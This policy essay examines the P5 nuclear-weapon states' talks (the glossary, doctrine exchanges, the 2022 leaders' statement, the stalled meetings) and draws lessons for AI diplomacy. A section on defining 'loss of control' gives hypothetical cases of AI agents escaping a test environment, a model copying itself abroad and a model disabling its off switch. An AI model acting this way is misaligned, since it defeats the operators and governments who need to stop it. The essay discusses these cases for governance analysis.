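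The talks continued at a lower level after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia chaired meetings in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July, but its brief press releases do not give the subjects. China then took over and convened experts from the five in Dubai on 4 December 2024 to discuss doctrine. According to the Chinese press release, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the participants had a "candid discussion" and agreed that it was timely for avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Britain has chaired the talks since September 2025. By its own account, it had held two meetings by the end of that year, with exchanges on doctrine, how each state sees strategic risk, and practical steps to reduce that risk.

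About two weeks before the Dubai meeting, Vladimir Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine, which widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The meeting gave Western officials a chance to ask their Russian counterparts what the new wording meant. The press release does not record whether anyone asked, or whether the Russians said anything that was not already in the published text.

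Outsiders have learned very little from the exchanges. In 2020 and 2021 the five repeatedly promised a side event at the Review Conference to present their doctrines to other states. The conference met in August 2022, but there seems to be no published account of a joint event on doctrine. Other states could read each government's published doctrine, but they would have gained something from hearing the five answer questions together.

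In King's College London's *Policy Recommendations* (2019), the organisers of the unofficial workshops before the London conference of 2020 suggested that every government answer the same questions in writing. Each would explain what role nuclear weapons play in its security strategy, how that role has changed since the Cold War, how its forces support the strategy, and in what circumstances it would consider using nuclear weapons. The five would collect the answers in one paper and hand out copies at the side event. This would have made differences between the doctrines, or a refusal to answer, easy to see. In December 2021, the five listed their preparations for the Review Conference and mentioned the side event but no joint paper.

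Participants have said that the talks help, but not how. Hoell concluded from his interviews that the doctrine discussions increased understanding and lowered the risk of miscalculation. The joint statements make the same claim, but none gives an example of something a government had misread and later saw differently.

Officials can also understand a doctrine without believing it. If Chinese officials judge other states mainly by what their weapons can do, as Li suggested, an American briefing on intentions will not reassure them much. They might accurately understand the stated American doctrine and still plan for what American weapons could do. That would be a gain in understanding, but it might make little difference to either side's weapons programmes.

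### Was the glossary trivial?

The Diplomat noted that some observers thought the glossary a distraction from disarmament. Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior American official for arms control, defended it as a necessary step towards understanding in a dangerous area, and Li agreed despite the gaps he had pointed out. WMD Junction's *Coming to Terms with Nuclear Terms* made a similar case, arguing that misinterpretation had become more likely as more states acquired nuclear weapons. The five states said in 2014 that the glossary would make later discussions easier. On this view, officials have to agree on simple terms and get to know each other before they can take on harder ones.

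The officials' case is partly a prediction, and so far it has not come true. After seven meetings over the two editions, the experts still had no definition of deterrence. The five were also already discussing doctrine in 2009, two years before they set up the working group, so they evidently did not need to agree on terms first.

The technical entries are easier to defend. If the five ever negotiate a treaty that lets foreign inspectors near warheads, they will need to agree on what an information barrier is, and it would be better to have done so beforehand. Translators and junior officials probably get some use out of the rest. But misunderstanding a term like "radiation sickness" is unlikely to lead to nuclear war, and the glossary offers little help with the words that might matter in a crisis.

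The doctrine exchanges probably did more good, because officials in a meeting can ask follow-up questions, which a glossary doesn't allow. This is only a guess, and confirming it would take evidence that the five governments keep private. The best evidence would be each government's internal assessments of the others from before and after a session. These would show, for example, whether American analysts changed their reading of a Russian phrase because of something they heard in Dubai. Another sign would be an official calling a counterpart from these meetings during a crisis and clearing up a mistake. For the glossary, it would be enough to know whether negotiators ever consult it. Historians may see some of these records in a few decades. For now the public has press releases, some only a paragraph long, written by governments that want the process to look worthwhile.

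### What "loss of control" might mean

Governments would face similar difficulties with AI. Suppose two of the five promised to tell each other about any "loss of control" over a frontier model. Government A takes this to mean that nobody can stop the model. Government B takes it to mean that the model has acted outside the limits its operator set, even if the operator could have stopped it at any time. Both definitions are reasonable, and the officials who agreed on the promise might never notice the difference.

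The table applies the two definitions to four cases. The first resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, assuming the company could have shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing. The second involves a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Case | Government A: nobody can stop it | Government B: it acted outside its limits |
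|---|---|---|
| Agents leave a test environment and attack another company before staff notice and shut them down | No | Yes |
| A developer publishes a model's weights, and strangers remove the safeguards and use it for crime | Yes, since nobody can recall the copies | No, since the model does what its users ask |
| A model copies itself to servers abroad, and staff cannot find all the copies | Yes | Yes |
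| During a test, a model disables its own off switch, but staff can still cut the power | No | Yes |

Each definition covers a case that the other leaves out, so neither is stricter overall. Government B would make its companies report every unauthorised action, and might send its partner a dozen notices a year. Government A would wait for a shutdown to fail, and might send none. Officials in A could conclude that B's companies were reckless, and officials in B could suspect A of hiding its accidents. The promise would then have made relations worse, even though both governments had kept it.

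Translation could widen the gap. In English, to control a machine normally means to direct it and be able to stop it. The related words in French and Russian can also mean checking or monitoring. In the 2015 glossary, the French experts translated "arms control" as *maîtrise des armements* and used *contrôle* for the monitoring of nuclear explosions. The Russian text of the 2022 edition uses *kontrolnoye oborudovanie* for monitoring equipment. A French or Russian official could therefore accept a text on "human control" of AI believing that a person watching a screen was enough, while the English-speaking side might expect that person to be able to intervene.

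An AI glossary entry would have to be more precise than most of the nuclear ones. A first draft might define loss of control as "an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by its operator, and the operator cannot stop it within one hour of trying". The hour is arbitrary, but arguing over a number would bring out disagreements that a vaguer phrase would hide. The entry would also have to specify who counts as the operator when one company builds a model and another runs it, and whether the definition covers published weights. The draft excludes the attack in the first row of the table, so the five states would need a second term for unauthorised actions that people can still stop, and would have to decide separately whether to report those too.

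The five could attach cases like those in the table, with an agreed answer for each. The cases would probably help officials more than the definition would, because someone handling an incident will look for the closest example. The text would need notes on the difficult words in all four languages and a review date, because AI changes too quickly for a glossary that takes four years to write.

### An AI doctrine exchange

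Agreeing on a definition would still not tell governments how the others would behave. For that they would need something like a doctrine exchange, and the questions that King's College London proposed for nuclear weapons adapt fairly well:

- What does each government use frontier models for in defence and intelligence, and what has it ruled out?
- How does it test and supervise the companies that build them, and who can order a company to shut a model down?
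- When would it treat harm done by a foreign AI system as an attack by the state where the system came from?

The last question is probably the most urgent. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Russian ministry, Russian officials would have to decide within hours whether it was a malfunction or a spying operation. They would judge better if they already knew how the US government would investigate and whom to call. American officials would want to know what evidence the Russians would accept as proof of an accident.

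Nuclear delegations have a published doctrine to start from. A government may have no equivalent for AI, so its delegation could arrive with nothing to present. Diplomats would also know less about AI than the companies do. Each delegation would need someone from the body that tests models in its country, and someone with the authority to say what the armed forces would do. Setting a date for the first session could still be useful in itself, because each government's ministries would have to agree on a position before presenting it to other governments.

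The five governments could also test whether their AI talks were working. Before each session, every delegation could write down what its government would do in a hypothetical incident and what it expected the other four to do. The delegations would compare answers at the session and repeat the exercise a year later with a new incident. If their predictions had improved, they would have learned something about each other. They could publish the share of correct predictions without revealing the answers, which would give outsiders better evidence than they have ever had about the nuclear sessions.

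## Did the January 2022 statement change anything?

The best-known result of the P5 process is the joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races that the five leaders issued on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and made nuclear threats, and many people concluded that the statement was worthless. Whether Russia broke it depends on what the five had promised, which was less than the headlines suggested.

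### What the leaders promised

In the first paragraph of the UK Government's text of the *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, the leaders call avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". That covers a war between Russia and the United States, but not one between Russia and Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons.

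They then affirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", without defining nuclear war. Most readers would count any use of a nuclear weapon as nuclear war, but a government that fired one at a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons might claim that it had not started a nuclear war.

In the next sentence, the five governments affirm that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". Each government can decide for itself what counts as defensive. Tarja Cronberg, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote in a set of reactions for the European Leadership Network that the five governments' nuclear policies contradicted this claim. If the weapons were only for defence, she argued, all five could promise never to use them first, but only China had.

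The leaders say they remain committed to their NPT obligations and quote the disarmament duty in Article VI. They were already under that duty, and they add no deadline or numerical target to it. They also reaffirm "the importance of addressing nuclear threats", which could refer to threats of nuclear use or to dangers such as proliferation. Neither reading commits them to stop making threats.

The leaders repeat that none of their weapons are targeted at each other or at any other state. Outsiders cannot check this, and a missile crew can enter new coordinates quickly. De-targeting mainly makes it less likely that an accidental launch would hit a city. Each government also intends to strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use, but the five make no joint commitment on this.

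The leaders created no body to monitor these pledges and set no deadline or date for another meeting. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, called the text "noticeably free of any concrete commitments or practical proposals".

### Where the sentence came from

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war at their first summit, in Geneva, and it appears in their joint statement of 21 November 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, mistakenly traces it to the Reykjavik summit of 1986 (Countryman, 2025, *The Potential of the P5 Process*). The error matters a little because in Geneva the sentence came with a good deal that the five left out in 2022.

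| Subject | Geneva, November 1985 | The five, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Same words |
| Conventional war | Importance of preventing "any war between them, whether nuclear or conventional" | "Avoidance of war" between nuclear-weapon states |
| Military superiority | Neither side will seek it | No mention |
| Arms cuts | Principle of 50% reductions; idea of an interim deal on intermediate-range missiles | Article VI repeated, with no figure |
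| Verification | To be agreed during the negotiations | Only in the words quoted from Article VI |
| Crisis communication | Experts to study risk reduction centres; satisfaction at a modernised hotline | No mention |
| Next steps | Leaders to visit each other's countries; regular meetings of foreign ministers | "Constructive dialogue", with no date |

A treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles followed in December 1987. Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence at the Washington summit where they signed the treaty, and the Los Angeles Times put the sentence in the headline of *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*. But the sentence did not start the arms negotiations, which the two governments had begun before Geneva. It may have helped Gorbachev at home by giving him something to show for the Geneva summit, which had settled little. He had failed to get Reagan to give up the Strategic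 Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. According to the National Security Archive (2005), he repeatedly stressed the anti-war language on his return and played down that dispute. The arms negotiations continued after Geneva, whereas in 2022 the five powers had none of their own for the sentence to support.

### How the five agreed on the text

P5 officials had used weaker language before. At their 2013 conference they noted the "serious consequences" of nuclear use and said they would give the highest priority to avoiding it. The five foreign ministers' 2020 statement on the NPT's fiftieth anniversary was briefer and more cautious than the leaders' 2022 statement, as Gittings notes in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*.

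China had wanted the Geneva sentence for several years. According to Bugos and Masterson (2022), in *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Reject Nuclear War*, the United States balked when China proposed a joint declaration at the 2020 conference in London. Russia said it had also asked Donald Trump to reaffirm the sentence with Vladimir Putin in 2018. The American position changed under Joe Biden, who repeated the sentence with Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Putin and Xi Jinping did the same on 28 June.

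That left France and the United Kingdom as the only holdouts. The European Leadership Network's *Impact case study* reports that some of their diplomats thought the sentence was self-evident, while others feared it would constrain nuclear policy unnecessarily. These objections are hard to reconcile, since a truism would constrain nobody. The network campaigned for the statement and sent Emmanuel Macron a private letter in December 2021. Its director later said this had made "a real impact", but he was judging his own organisation's work. London and Paris may have been influenced more by being the last two to hold out.

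Senior officials met in Paris on 2–3 December and adopted a communiqué, the first the five had agreed in many years, as France (2022) told the Conference on Disarmament. Countryman writes that during the negotiation of the leaders' statement each of the five insisted on adding text that diluted the original sentence. He does not say who added what, but some governments have given hints:

- China pushed for both the sentence and the passage on de-targeting. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said so the day after publication (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry*, 2022).
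- Russia claimed the whole statement as its initiative. Its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, drew attention to the passage on recognising each other's "security interests and concerns" (TASS, *Joint statement of five nuclear powers' leaders initiated by Russia*). Moscow was then demanding security guarantees from the United States and NATO, and PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022) linked the promise of dialogue to the talks due to start on 10 January.
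- The three Western governments probably cared most about the sentence on deterrence, which let them rule out nuclear war without ruling out first use. This is a guess from their policies.

The five had planned to release the statement for the opening of the Review Conference on 4 January. When the pandemic delayed the conference again, they published it anyway. SIPRI thought one motive was to placate other NPT parties, and the original timing supports that view.

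### Did it restrain anyone?

The statement could have restrained the five, given others some indication of their intentions, or provided a standard to hold them to. It is hard to find evidence that it restrained Russia. When Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, he warned that outsiders who intervened would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's deterrent forces on special alert, which the Revue Politique et Parlementaire took to be the second of four levels of readiness.

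Jean-Louis Lozier, a retired French vice-admiral who once ran the nuclear forces division of the armed forces staff, described Russia's approach as "aggressive sanctuarisation" in *Ukraine* (2022). A state practises this when it attacks a neighbour with conventional forces and uses nuclear threats to keep others from defending that neighbour.

Russian officials could argue that none of this broke the January text. Ukraine was not a nuclear-weapon state, and the leaders had set no limit on threats. The wording even allows the cynical argument that the threats served to "prevent war" between Russia and NATO.

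Russia did not use a nuclear weapon after the January 2022 statement, but there are more likely explanations than the statement itself, including fear of the American response and the lack of much military advantage in using one. The statement might have had some influence too, but nobody outside the Kremlin can measure it.

The statement did not make the five states' published doctrines more restrictive either. SIPRI had argued that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States should follow the logic of their own statement and renounce first use of nuclear weapons. Russia instead revised its doctrine in November 2024 to widen the circumstances in which it could use them. The leaders had also resolved to pursue constructive dialogue, but senior-level P5 meetings stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

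Some officials would not want the sentence to restrain anyone. Christopher Ford, who worked on arms control in the first Trump administration, told a meeting with Russian experts that a government's nuclear weapons cannot deter adversaries who believe it would never use them. He wanted Washington to treat the sentence as an earnest hope that left US determination to deter unchanged (Ford, 2025, *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue*). The five had already partly done this by following "must never be fought" with a sentence on deterrence. On Ford's reading, the statement is safe to sign but does not oblige the governments that signed it to do anything.

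### What it told other governments

The statement gave some readers a misleading signal. On 3 February 2022 the Stockholm Initiative (2022), a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that promotes practical disarmament steps, said it was encouraged by the statement and expected it to help strengthen the NPT. Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks later. Moscow had given up almost nothing by signing, so its signature was poor evidence of its intentions.

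Refusing to sign the statement would have been more informative than signing it. Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant to PIR Center, said it was banal for the five powers to call nuclear war bad, but that it would be worrying if they could not even say that. For the same reason, outsiders probably learned more about British and French doctrine from the months of hesitation in 2021 than from the final text.

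Later in 2022, the Russian foreign ministry said it "fully" reaffirmed the statement, The Jerusalem Post reported. This may have been more informative than the original signature, because Russia had spent months making threats and could have stayed silent. However, the ministry said its first priority was avoiding a clash between nuclear powers, which again left out Ukraine.

### A standard to cite against Russia

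The statement proved more useful to governments that wanted to criticise Russia. After the invasion, the non-proliferation directors of the G7, a group of seven large Western-aligned economies, welcomed the January text and said that Russia's talk of raising alert levels undermined the credibility of its commitment. They could accuse Russia of going back on a text it had accepted, and even claimed to have proposed, so Russia could less easily dismiss the criticism as based on a Western standard.

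The January statement did not rule out threats to use nuclear weapons. In November 2022, the G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Bali that did: "The use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." All five powers are G20 members, so within a year they had accepted language that they left out in January. The January statement may not have caused this change, because the G20 leaders did not cite it in that paragraph and were responding to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February.

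In May 2023 the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima, where they recalled the Bali declaration and called on Russia to recommit to the January 2022 principles "in words and deeds", according to the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Russia had endorsed those principles in the January statement, but by the time of the summit it had also announced plans to put nuclear weapons in Belarus. The G7's appeal does not seem to have changed Russia's policy.

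The G7 was also selective. The Arms Control Association pointed out in *G-7 Leaders Confront Human Cost of Nuclear War* that the Bali sentence covered every country's threats, while the Hiroshima text condemned only Russia's. A ban on all nuclear threats would be awkward for France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which rely on nuclear deterrence. Disarmament campaigners did apply the January statement to all five powers. Beatrice Fihn, then head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, contrasted it with the billions they were spending to modernise their arsenals.

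Others have used the January 2022 statement as a model. Experts from the five countries met in Geneva in December 2023, and the Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) records their call for similar declarations, including one on keeping a human in nuclear command. Countryman wanted the five to build on both the January statement and the Bali language. Xi, Trump and Putin repeated the sentence in their Shenzhen declaration in November 2026. It seems to have lasted because it is short and all five leaders accepted it.

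### What an AI statement might say

Fu Cong ended his 2022 briefing by proposing that the five hold deeper talks on several subjects, with artificial intelligence among them. He did not propose a separate forum for it or suggest any wording. An AI equivalent of the January statement might read:

> A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would harm every country, and people must always be able to stop the AI systems they build. We will each strengthen our national measures to prevent anyone from using AI to make biological weapons. If an AI system from one of our countries accidentally breaks into computers in another country, we will warn that country's government within 24 hours of finding out.

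The opening sentence would restrain governments very little. Read literally, it would stop developers from publishing model weights, but American and Chinese companies both publish them, so their governments would probably add a qualification, as the five did with deterrence. The second sentence resembles the 2022 pledge on unauthorised use, and each government would again judge its own performance. Only the 24-hour warning would require a specific act by a deadline. To keep that promise, a government would need its companies to report accidents, and might have to pass a law requiring them to do so.

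The others would learn little about a government's intentions from its signature, for the same reason that they learned little from Russia's in 2022. They would learn more from an actual warning, because it is embarrassing to admit that a system from your country has broken into someone else's. But if no warning came, the victim might decide that the intrusion was deliberate when the company had not noticed it. A government could also pass off a spying operation as an accident.

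Countries outside the group could quote all three sentences, but the last would be the most useful to them. After an intrusion like the one in June 2026, Australia could ask the United States when it first knew and whether it had met the 24-hour limit. With only the first two sentences, Australia could complain that the United States had not been careful enough, and American officials could reply that they were strengthening their national measures.

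## Why the nuclear talks stalled

A five-power AI channel would be of little use if it stopped whenever relations turned bad, as the P5 process partly has. Its principals, at under-secretary or deputy-minister level, last met in Paris in December 2021, and the five have held no formal conference since. Officials two levels lower kept meeting, though less often and only on nuclear posture and risk reduction. Countryman wrote in March 2025 that these meetings were the only meaningful contacts between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. He added that some participants found them more substantive than the senior talks.

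The five also stopped issuing joint texts. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' collection of P5 documents contains nothing they issued together after the leaders' statement of January 2022, only short notices from individual governments. Work on the fissile material treaty and the Southeast Asian protocol, both part of the 2019 plan, seems to have lapsed.

### Meetings since the invasion

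The five met in Dubai in February 2023 for their longest talks since the Paris conference, according to Bloomberg News' *Five Nuclear Powers Held Talks in Dubai in February* (2023), citing a Russian newspaper. The delegations came from foreign ministries, defence ministries and armed forces. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai* (2023) describes this mix as a sign that the governments were serious. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that defence officials also attended a meeting in Cairo that June.

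The table lists only the meetings that governments or journalists have disclosed, and some others never became public. Experts at a roundtable in December 2023 welcomed five working-level meetings in the previous twelve months, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023). Most of these probably took place under the American chair, because Russia took over in August 2023 and, according to SIPRI, convened no further meetings that year.

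| Date | Place | Chair | Level | Known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 February 2023 | Dubai | United States | Experts | Reducing the risk of nuclear war |
| 13–14 June 2023 | Cairo | United States | Working level | Risk reduction; doctrines |
| 29 February 2024 | Riyadh | Russia | Working level | Not disclosed |
| 23 July 2024 | Geneva | Russia | Working level | Not disclosed |
| 10 October 2024 | New York | China | Experts | Not disclosed |
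| 4 December 2024 | Dubai | China | Experts | Doctrines |
| Two meetings, September to December 2025 | Not disclosed | United Kingdom | Not disclosed | Doctrines; views of strategic risk; practical steps to reduce it |
| Week of 5 October 2026 | New York | France | Not disclosed | Doctrines and postures |

The latest meeting became public only because several diplomats described it anonymously for the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). When the article appeared in November, none of the five governments had said anything about the meeting's content or results.

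France took the chair from the United Kingdom in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under North* (2026). Its foreign minister had already listed what he wanted the five to discuss on 27 April, at the opening of the Review Conference: measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the entry into force of the nuclear test-ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability that might lead to a new security framework. This is a much wider agenda than the experts have had since 2022.

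Observers have blamed the stall on outside wars and rivalries, the forum's loose design, its members' conflicting aims, and their governments' loss of interest. A good explanation has to account for the conferences held after Russia took Crimea, the gap between 2016 and 2019, the break in 2022, and the survival of the expert meetings.

### After Crimea

Less than four weeks after Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014, Russian and Western officials met in Beijing for the fifth P5 conference. They heard a joint American and Russian briefing on New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and declared that the five were "now more engaged than ever in regular interactions". They met again in London in February 2015, while Russian-backed forces were fighting for the town of Debaltseve in eastern Ukraine.

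The talks continued in 2014 despite a war in Europe. Berger and Chalmers judged that year that Russia's relations with the West were worse than at any time since the late 1980s. Western governments had by then excluded Russia from the G8, which became the G7, but they kept the nuclear forum, partly because the five states had promised work by fixed dates. Their national reports were due that spring and the glossary a year later, and abandoning either would have embarrassed all five in front of the other NPT parties.

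### The gap between 2016 and 2019

Hoell and Persbo attribute the lack of conferences in 2017 and 2018 to worsening relations among the five. The five had many disputes in those years, but hostility alone does not seem to have been enough to stop them from meeting, since relations were no better when the conferences resumed. China took the chair in July 2018, the month in which the United States imposed its first large tariffs on Chinese goods. The Beijing conference met on 30 January 2019, and two days later the United States announced that it was suspending the treaty on intermediate-range missiles because of Russian violations.

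The lack of further plans seems to have mattered more. Berger and Chalmers noticed in October 2014 that the five had nothing planned beyond the first glossary and a field exercise for test-ban inspectors. Both were finished by mid-2015, and the next Review Conference was five years away. The five held one more conference, in Washington in 2016, where they agreed on a statement about the test-ban treaty.

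The gap could easily last because the forum had no secretariat to press France or Russia for a date when their turns came, and no rule that let another state step in. The conferences resumed only under China, which wanted the role at a time when a Review Conference was coming up in 2020.

Some governments had also lost interest. In a 2019 brief, Hoell reported that critics saw the lack of progress as a sign of a wider reluctance to disarm, while the five insisted the process was still valuable. A Russian contributor to the European Leadership Network's 2020 series of national perspectives wrote that Moscow considered the lack of tangible results a serious impediment. But the principals met in Geneva in April 2018, so no government had given up on the forum even in the worst year.

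### The break in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains the 2022 break in the talks better than a loss of interest does. In Paris in December 2021, the five states called the forum "a key mechanism" for understanding one another and planned to continue their work on risk reduction through the next NPT cycle. Their leaders issued the joint statement a month later. Senior contacts almost stopped after the invasion on 24 February, and nothing else that happened that winter accounts for the change.

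Countryman writes that political leaders in London, Moscow, Paris and Washington all resisted senior-level contact during the war in Ukraine, insisting on "no business as usual". They had not done so in 2014, but this time Russia had attacked the whole of Ukraine and made nuclear threats. A Western under secretary who met a Russian deputy minister would have seemed to accept this. After the postponed Review Conference ended in August 2022, the five also had no major deadline until 2026.

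A stronger institution might not have survived either. New START was a binding treaty with inspections and a standing commission that was supposed to meet twice a year. Russia postponed the commission's session in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. The P5 experts met in Dubai between those two decisions, when the United States and Russia could not agree on a date for talks about the treaty.

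The war explains less of the stall since 2025. Donald Trump met Putin in Alaska in August 2025, and he met both Putin and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. If presidents can meet, under secretaries could too. Yet no government has announced a principals' meeting of the five, even in the months before the 2026 Review Conference, when the five would previously have held a formal conference.

One likely reason is that the United States prefers a smaller group. TAG24's *G7 nations discuss worries over Russian and Chinese nuclear build-up* (2026) notes that Trump has backed a three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China. Such a deal would exclude France and the United Kingdom. Those two governments may also still be unwilling to restore senior contact with Russia. Because the five states decide by consensus, either government could keep the talks at a low level without having to defend the decision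 in public.

### Why the experts kept meeting

Expert meetings are easy to arrange and attract little notice. Several took place in Dubai, Cairo and Riyadh, so no Western minister had to explain why Russian officials were in their capital. The loose design of the P5 process also helped. It has no charter under which members could suspend Russia, so nobody had to decide whether to do so. After Russia took over the chair in August 2023, during the war in Ukraine, the other four members still attended the meetings in Riyadh and Geneva.

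Each government could also use the meetings for its own ends. The Russian news site 360.ru reported that spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said after the October 2024 meeting in New York that Russia would keep using the forum to convey its position on nuclear security. Western officials wanted to hear about Russian doctrine from the people who work on it. Both sides could find the meetings worth attending without trusting each other or agreeing on anything.

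The need for consensus still slowed the process. By March 2026, Russia's foreign ministry was discussing a possible expert meeting during that spring's Review Conference. Two days before the conference opened, Andrey Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, said in Sputnik's *Five Nuclear Powers May Hold Expert Meeting in NYC* (2026) that the arrangements were not complete. There is no public confirmation that the experts met. Countryman describes this kind of delay as a habit and says disputes over timing, venue, agenda and rank give governments an excuse to avoid more intensive talks.

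### Aims that conflict

Russia and the United States hold more than four-fifths of the world's nuclear warheads, so the five states have never agreed on which of them should limit which weapons. The United States wants China included in any negotiation with Russia. Russia wants Britain and France included, since their weapons are also meant to deter it. China has long said that the United States and Russia should reduce their arsenals first.

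In November 2026, the British-French nuclear steering group declared that an adversary threatening the vital interests of either country would face "the combined strength of both forces". That gives Russian officials a better argument that they have to count the two forces together, and probably alongside the American one.

China's reluctance to publish figures also has a military reason. A government with few weapons worries that published figures would tell an enemy planning a first strike how many it had to find. That argument gets weaker as the arsenal grows. In October 2026 the European Union criticised the Chinese build-up as "rapid and opaque" in the UN's disarmament committee, according to PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire*, while China called for an agreement not to use nuclear weapons first. China had earlier circulated a paper on that idea but had not discussed its substance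 with the other four powers, according to Countryman.

These disagreements have existed since the forum began, so they cannot explain why the five held a conference in 2015 but not in 2017. They are the reason the experts discuss only doctrine and risk reduction, since officials can describe their own policy without agreeing on whose weapons to count.

The French agenda goes beyond those subjects and will meet resistance on nearly every point. A moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons would mainly affect China, because the other four have already announced that they stopped. Talks on strategic stability would reopen the arguments over missile defence and British and French forces. The test-ban treaty has also become a subject of dispute.

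### The dispute over nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear test explosion, however small. All five states signed it, but it is not in force. France and the United Kingdom have ratified it, China and the United States have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The five used to cooperate more easily on the treaty than on anything else. Their technical experts met regularly to discuss it, and in the 2016 statement they acknowledged the "high effectiveness and reliability" of the system for detecting tests.

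The United States now accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of about ten tons of TNT. Nobody has independently confirmed the claim. The Hiroshima bomb was well over a thousand times as powerful as the alleged explosion. Such a small explosion is much harder to detect than an ordinary test, but it would still violate the test-ban treaty. The United States also stands by a disputed 2019 assessment that Russia has tested in secret, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

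On 1 May 2026 France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed that the five discuss better ways of detecting tests of any size. The topic suited the P5 process, which began as a British plan for weapons scientists to work on verification. But on 8 October, the week of the P5 meeting in New York, the American delegation to the UN held a public event to argue that the treaty could not be verified. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, repeated the charges against China and Russia. Diplomats who followed the event called his presentation "confrontational".

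Meanwhile, the Trump administration was talking to China separately. CNN reported that American officials had discussed mutual visits to test sites. It also reported that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied proposing any visits. If the two governments arrange visits, they will have settled the most technical item on the P5's agenda without France, Russia or the United Kingdom.

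### Three failed Review Conferences

NPT parties have failed to agree on a final document at three Review Conferences in a row, and at least one of the five played a large part in each failure. In 2015 the United States, supported by the United Kingdom and Canada, rejected the plan for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages on its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

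The 2026 conference ended on 22 May in a dispute between the United States and Iran. The final draft contained a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also protested that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the meeting and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

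Analysts disagree about what these failures have in common. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) points out that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that such issues should not be the focus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement, with 2026, when all five powers were divided among themselves and resisted serious talks about disarmament. Three days before the 2026 conference opened, France, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the other G7 countries in criticising the Chinese and Russian build-ups.

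The P5 process could not have prevented much of this. The five states had held six formal conferences by the 2015 Review Conference, the last one three months earlier, and their senior officials met in Paris before the 2022 Review Conference. Both review conferences failed over disputes the P5 process had no means of settling. A formal P5 conference in early 2026 would probably not have reconciled the United States and Iran either.

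The failed Review Conferences may have weakened the P5 process. The five states started it because they feared a bad Review Conference, and they repeatedly finished work in time for the next one. After three failures, each with a different state or pair of states to blame, officials have less reason to believe that a new joint paper would make any difference.

### An earlier five-power forum on arms sales

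The same five governments had tried a closed forum before. After the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush proposed that they restrain arms sales to the Middle East, since they supplied most of the region's imported weapons. They met in Paris in July 1991 and in London that October, where they adopted guidelines against sales that would prolong a conflict or upset a region's military balance. They also promised to inform each other about deliveries of tanks, aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons. The United States wanted notice before a sale went ahead, which China opposed, and the five were still arguing about it when they met in Washington in May 1992.

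On 2 September 1992, Bush told workers at the Texas factory that made F-16 fighters that he would sell 150 of the planes to Taiwan. He was running for re-election, and the factory needed orders. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, regarded the sale as a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce arms sales to the island. It stopped attending the five-power talks, and they never resumed.

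China gave up the talks over Taiwan, which had nothing to do with the Middle East, but the talks had done little to limit arms sales by any of the five. Nine days after the Taiwan announcement, Bush said he would sell 72 F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia, which was within the region the talks were supposed to cover.

China has continued to attend P5 meetings despite US arms sales to Taiwan. Washington approved the sale of 66 more F-16s to Taiwan in August 2019, and Chinese officials still attended the P5 conference in London six months later. On 17 July 2024, China suspended its bilateral arms control talks with the United States because of arms sales to Taiwan. Six days later it took part in the P5 meeting in Geneva, and the following month it became chair of the P5 process.

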